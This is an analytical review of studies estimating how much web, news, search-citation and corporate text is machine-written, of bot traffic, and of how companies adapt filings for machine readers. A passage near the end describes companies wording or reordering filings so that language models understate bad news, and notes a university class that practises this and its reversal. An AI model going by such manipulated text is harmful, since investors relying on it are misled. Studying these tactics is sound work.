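The two studies of the stock differ from each other by a margin that the distinction between stock and flow cannot explain. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, while Bestvater and colleagues found 10% a month earlier. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, a free detector from the company that also supplied one of Graphite's detectors. At the rate the share for English pages was changing, the one-month difference accounts for about one percentage point of the gap.

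Uncorrected errors are the obvious suspect, since only one of the teams corrected for them. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the Pew Research Center pages from before ChatGPT, so *f* is about 1%. For errors alone to turn a true share of 32.8% into a flagged share of 10%, the sensitivity would have to satisfy:

32.8% = (10 − 1) / (s − 1), which gives s ≈ 28%

For the correction to explain the gap between the two teams' results, the detector would have to miss more than seven in ten machine-written pages. On the English test collections that Visokay and colleagues used, it caught between 66% and 100% of machine-written text. The fitted values they publish for actual web pages imply a sensitivity of over 90% since 2022. Their correction can therefore have added very little, and the detector must have flagged about 30% of their English pages before it was applied. The two teams thus got very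 different results from the same software even before correction.

Much of the difference comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens and menus, and only 58% of the pages in the archive passed this filter. If the same proportion of English pages passed, including all the machine-written pages in the Pew sample, the 10% would become about 17%. That is the largest effect the filter could have, so at least half of the gap must have another cause.

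The teams also gave the detector different text. Pew Research Center used the full body text of each page, whereas Visokay and colleagues first used software to remove navigation and other repeated material. A machine-written article surrounded by menus and legal notices may well look more human to the detector than the same article on its own.

The two studies also used different cut-offs. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). Pew Research Center counted pages that scored 0.2 or more, a cut-off chosen to match the results of Pangram's more accurate commercial product. Visokay and colleagues chose the score at which the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written test passages. That cut-off flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, several times the rate in the Pew study. The Visokay sample contains unusually many pages from prominent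 sites, where the detector errs more often, but even on obscure sites it wrongly flagged more than 2.5% of pages. Different text or a looser cut-off could explain the higher rate, and probably both contributed.

The definition of an English page may also matter. If the Pew sample included pages that mix English with another language, the fair comparison is with Visokay and colleagues' average for English-only and mixed-language pages combined, which is about 28%.

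Visokay and colleagues tried to reconcile the results. They calculate that without the page filter and the text extraction, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. The Pew figure of 10% lies below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it. Their calculation suggests that the filter and the extraction explain most of the gap, leaving between three and nine points. The cut-off is the most likely explanation for the rest.

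Running both cut-offs on one set of recent pages would easily settle the matter. The lower figure, 10%, has some independent support, but it is limited. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through the commercial detector, and the two versions agreed on 96% of them. High agreement is expected when nearly every page is human-written, and Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for this, was a more modest 0.61 out of 1. Visokay and colleagues used a commercial detector only to check pages from before 2022, so the check could confirm that flags on those pages were false positives but not that flags on recent pages were correct. A fair reading of both studies is that machines wrote or edited somewhere between a sixth and a third of English pages with a reasonable amount of text. A forecast question on this subject should name the study it uses, because the choice of study could affect the answer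 more than several years of growth.

### What detectors miss

Detectors tend to become less reliable as models improve. He and Govindan used Binoculars, a free detector that looks for text that is unusually predictable to a language model. In 2025, it worked well on sites they had created with the commercial website builder Wix. In September 2026, after Wix had overhauled its product, they created 67 more sites, and Binoculars detected none of them. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3, but still caught most of those from some other 2026 models, such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

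If a detector misses text from newer models, machine-written text can appear to decline. In He and Govindan's data, the share of new sites that were mostly machine-written rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in the first half of 2025, then dipped. They suspect that site owners had switched to newer models, so they treat their recent figures as lower bounds. Pangram's commercial detector caught all of the new Wix sites, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Researchers who want a long, public series therefore have to accept either a high cost or a less accurate detector.

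Visokay and colleagues also used Binoculars as a second detector on pages containing English, but it added very little. In the latest snapshots, it confirmed only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, and their model treats it as scarcely better than chance on web pages. Their headline figure therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. It also assumes that Open Pangram's error rates changed once, around the start of 2022, and have been stable since. When they let the false positive rate drift freely in a small pilot, the estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The model cannot easily distinguish a rise in machine-written text from a rise in the detector's false positive rate. The narrow interval of 22.9% to 24.4% does not account for this uncertainty.

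All of the studies in the table except He and Govindan's use Pangram's software, as does most of the work on news described below. If the software misses certain kinds of machine-written text, nearly every series will miss them too. A forecaster should therefore count these studies as one or two sources of evidence instead of five.

Edited text is harder to classify than unedited model output. Of 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with language models, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. Each may be right by its own standard, because there is no agreed point at which help with wording turns a human text into a machine text. Visokay and colleagues also found that Pangram's detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which a model had written less than a quarter of the words. Graphite tested its detectors only on articles that a model had written outright,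 so it did not measure how often they miss machine drafts that an editor has reworked. The plateau it found could partly reflect publishers switching to such edited drafts.

Detection errors that average out across millions of pages can be serious for one author. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. Visokay and colleagues, who recount the case, note that the author denies using AI and that the organisers have not reached a conclusion. Detectors can also flag very old texts. A method by He and Govindan classified a site hosting the Bible as machine-written, because the Bible appears so often in training data that language models can easily predict its text.

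### Where machine-written text concentrates

Machine-written text is most common on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted web domains by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those are. In the least connected group, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. In the most connected group, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, 11.6% of pages did.

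The two least connected groups account for 79% of the growth since the end of 2021, largely because they hold about 70% of the pages. The share also rose faster there, by 24 points compared with 16 elsewhere. The well-connected part of the web is changing as well, and each of its pages is likely to have more readers. Measuring how much machine-written text people actually see would require data on attention.

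Money seems to be an important motive for running machine-written sites. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 80% of mostly machine-written sites and 60% of the others. Subscription and donation links were less common on the machine-written sites, which suggests that their owners want passing visitors more than regular readers. Some owners work on a large scale. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had published over 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author.

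Older sites are changing too. Among 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch, 14% shifted markedly towards machine-like text, whereas chance alone would have produced such a shift in about 1%. Readers who learned to trust a site years ago may not notice if machines now write it.

Universities and governments use much less machine-written text on their sites, or at least publish less that detectors can recognise. The two studies of the stock disagree about levels but agree about the order:

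| Type of address | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The lowest figures are uncertain. Bestvater and colleagues had only 669 .gov pages for the first half of 2026, so 0.8% represents about five pages, too small a sample to show a real fall from 1.7% in the second half of 2024. Visokay and colleagues had many more pages, but their main detector wrongly flagged 3.4% of English .gov pages from before 2022, which is a large error to remove from an estimate of 5.8%. The .gov pages are still worth monitoring because they supply many of the facts that journalists and AI assistants repeat, so a rise there would matter more than the same rise on roofing contractors' websites.

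English pages contain more machine-written text than others. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The gap remained when they compared pages of similar length, type and prominence. The size of the gap is uncertain because Open Pangram caught only 36% of machine-written test passages in other languages, and those passages came from models of about 2023. Under the assumptions they tried, the non-English figure mostly ranged from 13% to 18%. That figure pools all non-English languages, including Japanese and Spanish, so it is not an estimate for any one of them.

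### News

In 2025, machine-written text was much rarer in newspapers than in online articles generally. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online that summer, and it flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). If the detector made mistakes at the rates Graphite measured, the corrected figure would be a little over 7%.

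AI use was more common in smaller local papers, in papers owned by certain groups, and in coverage of weather and technology. This is consistent with newspapers using AI where they are short of reporters, although the study did not test why they used it. Opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* were an exception. They were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-generated text as the same papers' news articles, and many of the flagged pieces carried the names of prominent public figures. A newspaper can print a good deal of machine-written argument from outside contributors even if it keeps its own reporters from using AI.

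Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of authors and 94% of publishers had not disclosed any use of AI. Flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain invented claims. This doesn't prove that AI caused the errors, since an understaffed paper might make more mistakes even without it. Still, undisclosed use combined with a higher error rate is more worrying than the 9% alone, because readers have no cue about which articles to check.

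Some news sites are written entirely by machines. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, keeps a list of what it calls AI content farms, which publish large amounts of AI-generated and often inaccurate material to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues) listed 3,006 of these sites on 17 March 2026.

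The list of content farms had doubled to 3,000 sites within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month, according to The Decoder. Doubling in a year implies an average of about 125 new sites a month, so the recent pace was at least twice as fast. But in the same month NewsGuard (2026) announced a new system, built with Pangram, that identifies such sites in real time. Better detection would make the list grow faster even if owners were launching sites at the same rate as before. The list also doesn't include a total number of news sites, so it can't be used to calculate what share are content farms, and it doesn't measure whether anyone reads them. A random sample of news sites, checked the same way each year, would be much more useful for judging the trend.

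## Measuring how much of what people see is carried or chosen by machines

The production share counts every published item equally, however many people read it. Suppose machines write 90 of the 100 articles published in a day and each attracts 10 readers, while the 10 human-written articles attract 1,000 readers each. The production share is 90%, but only 900 of the 10,900 readings, or about 8%, are of machine-written articles. The machine share of readings can also be higher than the production share, if machines write only a few items but a popular feed shows them to everyone.

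The exposure share is harder to measure because the best records of what people look at are on their own devices and in the logs of large companies. Outsiders mostly work with substitutes, such as links, search rankings, surveys and counts of requests to websites. They also have to record separately whether machines wrote, carried or chose the content, because an assistant's answer is machine-written even when people wrote all its sources.

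### Weighting pages by their links

The study by Visokay and colleagues, which sorted web domains into six tiers by PageRank, contains most of what is needed for a rough estimate of exposure. A domain's PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. Multiplying each tier's AI share by its share of that time, then adding the results, gives an estimate that counts prominent pages more heavily.

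| Tier | Share of pages | Share of surfer's time | Pages with AI text | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4.2% | 30.2% | 11.6% | 3.5 |
| Upper-middle | 5.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% | 1.3 |
| Middle | 9.4% | 11.2% | 13.2% to 27.5% | 1.5 to 3.1 |
| Lower-middle | 15.0% | 11.8% | 13.2% to 27.5% | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| Bottom | 28.3% | 15.4% | 13.2% to 27.5% | 2.0 to 4.2 |
| Tail | 38.0% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 5.9 |

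Visokay and colleagues state the AI share for three tiers and only plot it for the other three. The share rises from each tier to the next, so the plotted values must lie between 13.2% and 27.5%, which puts the total between about 16% and 21%.

The study's overall figure, 23.6% of pages, narrows this range. Weighted by pages, the three tiers with stated values contribute 11.6 points of it. The other three must supply the remaining 12 points from 52.7% of the pages, so their average AI share is about 22.8%. They take up 38.4% of the surfer's time:

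exposure share ≈ 3.5 + 1.3 + (38.4% × 22.8) + 5.9 ≈ 19%

The exact result is 19.4%, which is probably a little too high. The 22.8% is weighted towards the Bottom tier, which has the most pages and the most AI text of the three but a smaller share of the surfer's time. The shares of pages and time are also averages over all snapshots since 2019, whereas the AI shares are for August 2026.

Weighting by links therefore lowers the estimate by only about a fifth, even though AI text is less than half as common in the top tier as in the tail. The drop is small because the random surfer still spends over a fifth of the time on the least connected sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. Real readers probably spend much less time there. If they spent all their time in the top tier, the estimate would be 11.6%. That number depends heavily on the correction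 for detector errors, because the main detector wrongly flagged 7.9% of the top tier's English pages from before 2022, compared with 2.5% in the bottom tier.

Links are a poor proxy for attention in other ways too. People reach most pages through search engines, feeds, apps and bookmarks, and seldom by following links from one page to another. Site templates often link automatically to the software behind them, so the top tier includes many web infrastructure sites, such as WordPress.org, Wix and Mozilla, which few people visit to learn about the world. Much of social media is missing. Each domain gets a single score, so a newspaper's front page gets no more weight than an old article in its archive. The 19% is best treated as a check on the production figures, and a forecast question should not depend on it.

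### AI text in search results and citations

Search rankings are closer to what people see, since few users look far beyond the first results. Graphite's figure of 14% for articles ranking in Google is similar to the results in Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*. AI text made up at least 80% of the content on 9.0% of top-ranking pages and between 50% and 80% on another 8.8%, so machines seem to have written most of the text on nearly 18% of these pages. Another 27.5% scored between 20% and 50%, which could reflect light editing or detector errors.

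Ahrefs also found that heavily AI-written pages become gradually less common from tenth position to first. This is some evidence that live search does not favour machine-written text. But the highest-ranking sites may simply be older and better known, and use less AI, so the finding does not show that Google recognises such text and ranks it lower. Like Graphite, Ahrefs has customers who want to rank well and would like to hear that AI text is safe to publish.

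AI assistants draw on a wider range of pages than the first screen of search results. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used software that imitated a user on the ordinary web interfaces, so that they would collect the sources a real person would see. The four assistants cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 19,154, and Pangram's commercial detector classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

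That is probably an underestimate. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tried the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI "slop", it missed 31.4% of them. The detector made no false accusations in a test on 200 human-written texts, so the correction from the previous section becomes:

p = (16 − 0) / (68.6 − 0) = 23%

This corrected figure is uncertain because the sample of 105 articles is small and people may have written some of them. Cited pages may also be easier or harder to classify than articles from slop sites. Still, the assistants clearly do not filter out most machine-written text.

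Machines write 16% to 23% of the pages that AI assistants cite. That is well below their share of new articles, which is half, but within the range of estimates for English pages as a whole, so whether assistants appear to avoid machine-written pages depends on the comparison. To find out whether assistants prefer human sources, researchers would need to run the same detector on the pages that each assistant retrieved but did not cite.

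AI-generated sources made up 27.8% of Copilot's citations, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT cited many more sources per question, so the gap between it and Copilot is smaller in absolute terms, at roughly two AI-generated sources per question for Copilot and one for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's percentage is also somewhat low because the total includes pages whose text the researchers could not extract. Graphite's figure for ChatGPT and Perplexity together was 18%, about twice as high. Graphite counted articles, while Allaham and Diakopoulos counted every kind of source, including Wikipedia and government sites, so the two results may well be compatible.

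The AI-generated sources were spread over 1,754 domains, two-thirds of which had only one. Blocking the 35 domains with the most such sources would remove only about a quarter of the total, and these include Reddit and an American government archive of medical papers, which hardly anyone would want to block entirely. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for disclosures of AI use on 200 flagged pages and found none, so readers get little help from the pages in recognizing AI-generated sources.

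One of those 35 domains, factually.co, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". When an assistant cites it, a person who follows the citation finds another machine's interpretation of the evidence, not a human source. The assistants gave no sources in 8.8% of their responses, and in about one in nine responses about health. A study of citations cannot measure what users see in those cases.

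### Assistants as a source of news

About half of American adults use AI chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Pew Research Center, but most of this use has little to do with news. The best international figures are in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report. The institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, does not sell assistants or search tools. In its survey, the share who use a chatbot for news at least weekly rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and only 1% called AI their main source of news.

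Growth was fastest in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and in Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through platforms. Age also matters, as 17% of the youngest group get news from chatbots each week, compared with 5% of the oldest. A global average could therefore stay low for years while chatbots became a main source of news in a few countries or for one generation. A forecaster should follow some individual countries as well as the average.

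Among people who are extremely interested in news, 19% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. For now, most users probably have other sources they could check an answer against. It would be more worrying if use spread among people who read no other news. The survey's question about people's main source is useful for tracking this, but the figure is only 1%, so a small sampling error could hide a doubling.

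The weekly figure also doesn't measure how much news people get this way, since someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who asks fifty. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest headlines and 34% ask for summaries. A third ask the chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable, and this use ranks highly in places with less press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and where trust in news is low, such as Hungary. It could help people get around a controlled press. But it also means they rely on the chatbot for some of the checking that would otherwise reveal its mistakes, and they would find it harder to notice a bias that affected both its answers and its judgments of sources.

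Only 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, compared with 44% of those who use them. Experience with chatbots may have increased users' trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more willing to try them. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Lost clicks

For 30 years, most websites let search engines copy their pages for free and received visitors in return. *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* (McKay and Spina, 2026) calls this a social contract and argues that it is collapsing because people who get an answer from an assistant don't need to follow the links beneath it. Some sites have responded by blocking AI companies' crawlers.

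Blocking AI crawlers could make the assistants' sources worse. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely to block these crawlers than sites that carry misinformation are. They also found very few news outlets among the 25 domains that the assistants cited most often. If reputable publishers keep withdrawing, assistants will have to rely more on the remaining sites, including machine-written ones whose owners are happy to have them copied.

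Across 27 countries, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of people always or often click through to a news source from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. Commentators could easily take this as proof that chatbot users hardly ever click. But the percentages include people who never use the service in question, and only 9% of people in these countries use chatbots for news:

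4% / 9% ≈ 44%

Over two-fifths of people who use chatbots for news say they click through always or often. The true share may be lower, since the figures are self-reported and people tend to remember the more respectable habit. They are more likely than users of search and social media to say they click to verify a story or learn about its source. People who do this retain some ability to catch an assistant's errors.

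Measuring how many clicks publishers have lost to AI summaries requires an estimate of how many they would have received without them. Comparing searches that produce a summary with searches that do not is a weak test, because search engines show summaries only for some kinds of question. Google, for example, disables its AI Overviews for certain news queries, especially about breaking stories. A question with a one-line answer might have produced few clicks even without a summary. It would be much better to show the summary to a random half of users asking the same question. Google could easily run this experiment, but it has an interest in the outcome, as do the publishers who report falling traffic. Outside researchers could run it with volunteers and a browser extension that hides the summary.

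Counts of lost clicks should also separate publishers that need people to visit their sites, such as newspapers funded by advertising, from those that only need people to get the information, such as health agencies.

### Recommendation feeds

A recommendation feed is a stream of items that software picks and orders for each user. Machines choose close to 100% of these items by design, so the machine-chosen share can hardly rise and is useless as a warning sign.

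The share of items that come from accounts the user never chose to follow would be more informative. Suppose one person sees posts only from 200 accounts she follows, in an order chosen by software. She could visit those accounts herself to find out what the feed left out. Another person, whose feed is mostly posts from strangers, could not reconstruct it because he would not know where to look. Software orders both feeds entirely, but the second person depends on it much more.

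Platforms can calculate this share from their own logs, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Companies could also define a recommended item differently, for example by including or leaving out advertisements and posts shared by friends. A forecast question would need the same definition every year and data from a source that doesn't depend on the platform's cooperation, such as volunteers who let researchers record their feeds.

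Distrust seems to keep people away from chatbots more than from social media feeds. The Reuters Institute found that people in countries with low trust in chatbots for news also use them less, but this link is much weaker for social media. The institute suggests that people turn to a chatbot deliberately but often come across news on social media while doing something else. People who distrust what they see there may keep seeing it, so falling trust in a platform is weak evidence that it has lost its audience.

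### Automated traffic

Automated traffic means requests to websites made by software, including crawlers, scrapers and AI agents. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of the webpage requests recorded in June 2026 by Cloudflare, which runs a network that sits between millions of websites and their visitors. Bots reached that share earlier than the company's chief executive had predicted. The figure covers only requests for HTML pages (the documents that contain a page's text and layout) on Cloudflare's network.

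Counting only pages makes a big difference. When a person opens an article, the browser also requests images, fonts and scripts, while a crawler may take the page and leave the rest. Suppose a browser makes 30 requests for each page and a bot makes one. Bots that account for 57.5% of page requests would then account for about 4% of all requests:

57.5 / (57.5 + 42.5 × 30) = 4.3%

Page requests are a sensible measure for studying reading, but people who see only the headline "bots are most of the internet" cannot tell whether it is based on page requests or another measure.

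Thales, a French security company, put the bot share of traffic at 53% in the 2026 edition of its *Bad Bot Report*, which probably describes traffic in 2025. It says bots overtook people in 2023, three years before the date Cloudflare gives. Each company sees a different part of the web, and they may also classify visitors differently. When the share is close to half, a small difference in method can move the date by years, so the bot share on one company's network is a better thing to forecast than the year bots overtake people.

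Bot detection makes mistakes in both directions, much as text detection does. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems misfired on 7% to 15% of real traffic. If Cloudflare's system wrongly labelled 15% of human requests as automated and missed no bots, the true share would be:

(57.5 − 15) / (100 − 15) = 50%

But AI agents that browse like people often get past the filters, which would make the true share higher than the measured one. The majority is therefore less certain than a figure as precise as 57.5% suggests.

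HUMAN Security, another firm that tracks bots, calculates that crawlers collecting training data make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. Their share is shrinking because other kinds of AI traffic are growing faster. Scraper traffic rose about sevenfold in a year, and traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose nearly eightyfold, presumably from a very low base. These figures don't give the training crawlers' share of all bot traffic, which also includes ordinary search crawlers and programs that check whether a site is working, so multiplying 57.5% by 67.5% would be a mistake.

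Cloudflare, Thales and HUMAN Security sell protection against unwanted bots, so an alarming total helps their business. They are also among the few organisations with the data. An independent researcher could at least ask them to publish their definitions and to continue their old data series when they improve their methods.

The number of page requests is a poor measure of how much people read. An agent looking for a cheap flight may open 50 pages for one person, who sees only the result. A training crawler's request counts once whether developers later discard the page or it influences a model's answers to millions of people. A person who spends 20 minutes reading an article also makes one page request. Requesting a page is also different from expressing an opinion, so a bot majority among visitors does not mean that bots dominate public debate.

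Economic activity through agents also lags far behind traffic. The research firm PitchBook estimates that agents handle about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly give them. Website owners and programmers have begun to design for machine readers, which is a better sign that machine readership is growing. Osmonbekov reports that about a quarter of developers now build their APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, mainly for agents. If publishers also began to write primarily for machines, human readers would lose influence over what publishers produce, even if their reading habits stayed the same.

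Hidden bots also make exposure harder to measure. The marketing firm Seer Interactive warns that agents browsing like people can inflate a site's engagement figures and distort the time visitors appear to spend there. A publisher could then see steady readership while people were leaving. Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting a panel of volunteers and recording what appears on their screens. The same panel could measure AI text, recommended posts and clicks from AI summaries if it covered phones and apps as well as web browsers.

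## Tracking economic information: filings, markets and forecasts

Finance took up machine reading earlier than most fields because company reports are public, follow a standard structure and can be worth money within seconds. American listed companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them in a free online archive called EDGAR. For years the SEC also published logs of who downloaded what. Researchers could therefore see software become the main reader of these reports, and check whether companies changed their wording in response.

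### Machine readers of company filings

*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses the logs to separate machine downloads from human ones. It classes a download as automated if the logs attributed it to a web crawler, or if it came from an internet address that downloaded the filings of more than 50 different firms that day. It counts only downloads made within a week of a filing's release. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to 165,318,719 in 2016, doubling about every 18 months. Their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78% over the same period and reached 92% in the first half of 2017.

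The 50-firm rule can overcount or undercount machine readership. A program may download a filing that is never analysed, so Cao and colleagues treat their count as an upper bound. But the rule also classes a program that follows only 40 firms as a person, and the published figures suggest that such errors were common. If machines made 39% of downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016, the remaining downloads grew from about 0.56 million to 47 million, or more than eightyfold. Human interest in company accounts is unlikely to have grown that much. An alternative rule, which counts requests instead of firms, classes almost all recent downloads as automated.

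Who downloaded the filings supports the idea that machines were reading them and not just storing them. Five of the ten investment institutions with the most machine downloads were hedge funds known for quantitative trading, including Renaissance Technologies, Two Sigma and Citadel. Trading also started sooner after the release of filings that normally attracted many machines. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads brought forward the first trade in a profitable direction by 13 to 22 seconds. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which Cao and colleagues interpret as a sign that slower investors were at a greater disadvantage.

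### How companies changed their wording

Much of the software that read filings in those years judged their tone by counting negative words, usually from a general-purpose psychological dictionary developed at Harvard. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald reported that nearly three-quarters of the dictionary's negative words, such as "liability", are not bad news in a company report. They published a list made for finance, which soon became the standard for such software.

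Cao and colleagues used the publication of the new word list in 2011 to test whether companies were writing with software in mind. If they were, companies with many machine readers should have started avoiding the words on the new list after 2011, but not the words on the old one. The researchers measured each company's expected machine readership from downloads of its earlier filings, so the wording of a new filing could not affect the measure. They compared filings from before and after 2011.

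As predicted, after 2011 a one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine readership went with about one fewer negative word from the finance list per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 16. There was no similar fall for the Harvard list. Filings with the most and the fewest machine readers had followed similar trends until 2011 and then diverged. The words companies used less often included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "omitted".

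The economy could account for some of the change in individual words. The earlier period, 2004 to 2010, includes a financial crisis, and companies had less to say about "restructuring" in the recovery that followed. The economy explains the main result less well, because that result compares companies in the same years and allows for differences in size, profitability and growth. In a later abstract of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao adds a second event, the release of the language model BERT in 2018, and reports that the effect was stronger among companies that needed outside finance or faced less risk of being sued. Such companies have more to gain, or less to lose, from sounding cheerful.

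One word in 1,000 is a small change, but nobody had to coordinate it, and the software involved was little more than a word counter. Some other adjustments were harmless. For example, companies with more machine readers also formatted their tables so that programs could extract the numbers, which the SEC encouraged. Changes in tone are more troubling because companies publish only one version of a filing, so people also read the wording chosen for machines.

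Researchers can no longer repeat the study with public data. The SEC stopped publishing the logs after June 2017, which is why the main analysis ends in 2016. It has since released a second set covering May 2020 to June 2025, but the records between the two sets are gone, according to the SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015, last updated in 2026). The SEC's list of variables shows that the newer files give only the time of each request and the document requested. Without internet addresses, researchers cannot count how many firms' filings each visitor fetched. The SEC could solve this without identifying visitors by publishing a daily total of downloads from addresses that pass the 50-firm test.

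### Language models as readers

Investors now also give filings to language models, which are less likely to be misled by synonyms. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies have responded by drafting filings so that models are more likely to miss or understate bad news. It doesn't name any of these companies, so the practice could be rare. It also describes a University of Chicago class in which Bradford Levy has students try it. The students aren't allowed to rewrite a filing but can reorder its paragraphs, which works because some models give less weight to the middle of a document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

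A model may fail to account for bad news in a company filing simply because the filing is long. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) tested whether deleting a real disclosure from each of 20 company filings changed a model's investment judgment. When the model saw only an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), deleting clearly bad news made its judgment slightly more favourable, by 0.042 on the study's scale. When it saw the complete filing, the deletion made no difference, even though the same model could find the passage in all 20 complete filings when asked.

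That experiment was small and exploratory, and the excerpt result held only for the most capable of the freely downloadable models tested. If it holds more widely, an investor who checks that an assistant can find a fact will learn little about whether that fact affected the assistant's overall verdict. Asking specific questions would be safer than asking for an overall verdict. The result is also relevant to a dispute at the SEC, whose chairman is considering cuts to some required disclosures. Length made the overall judgment worse in this experiment, although Levy's argument that AI makes the length of filings matter less may be true for finding a particular fact.

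Companies can also respond to AI processing of their information by disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* reports that firms whose information AI processed more heavily cut their voluntary disclosures after ChatGPT's launch. The proposed explanation is that investors who know that AI summaries can contain fabrications trust them less, so a company gains less by volunteering information, and it is harder to notice when a company withholds it. Investors processed information faster, but the study found no net improvement in the quality of the information. A count of machine-written text would miss this loss because the withheld disclosures were never published.

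### Machine-written text from companies

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of AI text in business. It estimates the share of AI text in whole collections instead of classifying each document, and it counts text that a model substantially modified as well as text it wrote. In September 2024, the share was 23.8% on Newswire, a service that distributes press releases, and about 16% on PR Newswire, which generally serves larger companies. For press releases issued on these services before ChatGPT, the method gave 2% to 3%, which is roughly its false positive rate.

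AI text was less common in job postings, at 3% to 4% of those on LinkedIn in 2023. Most postings came from large firms, which often reuse old advertisements. Among small firms the share was 5% to 10%, and it reached 15% for some kinds of job at small firms founded after 2015. Jobseekers may have trouble telling such firms apart if their advertisements sound alike.

Consumers also use AI to write to regulators. By August 2024, about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was AI-written or substantially AI-modified. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%, versus 17.4% elsewhere), so AI may be helping people who would otherwise struggle to write a formal complaint. This rise in machine-written text could increase people's influence, provided the agency can handle any increase in volume.

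Growth slowed sharply in all of these series in the second half of 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest either that most willing users had already adopted AI or that text from newer models had become harder to detect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the series end at different dates between October 2023 and September 2024.

The updates since then are much less rigorous. Barron's searched American companies' press releases, filings and call transcripts for variants of "It's not just X, it's Y", a well-known habit of chatbots. It found about 46 documents in 2022, 49 in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025, according to The Decoder. The count roughly doubled in each of the last two years, but it doesn't show what share of documents contain the phrase or how many human writers have picked it up. The measure may also stop working now that outlets such as Fortune (2026)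 have named and quoted companies that used the phrase, since communications staff can delete it as easily as their predecessors deleted "misstatement".

AI text seems to be rarer in formal disclosures than in press releases. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention When AI Writes for AI* puts it at up to 4.5% of new content in 2024, but CommPRO is a public relations trade site, not the original source. Esade's *When AI writes risk*, by an author of the research it describes, reports a 38% rise in AI-generated sentences in the sections where companies describe their risks. The absolute increase may be small. If the detector flagged 3% of sentences before ChatGPT, nearly all by mistake, a 38% rise would bring the figure to only 4.1%.

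Irons, in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, provides a good check that rises in AI-like text are real. When executives present results to investors, they read prepared remarks and then answer questions. After early 2023, AI-like text became more common in the remarks but not in the answers. If detectors were reacting to a general change in how executives talk, the answers should have changed too.

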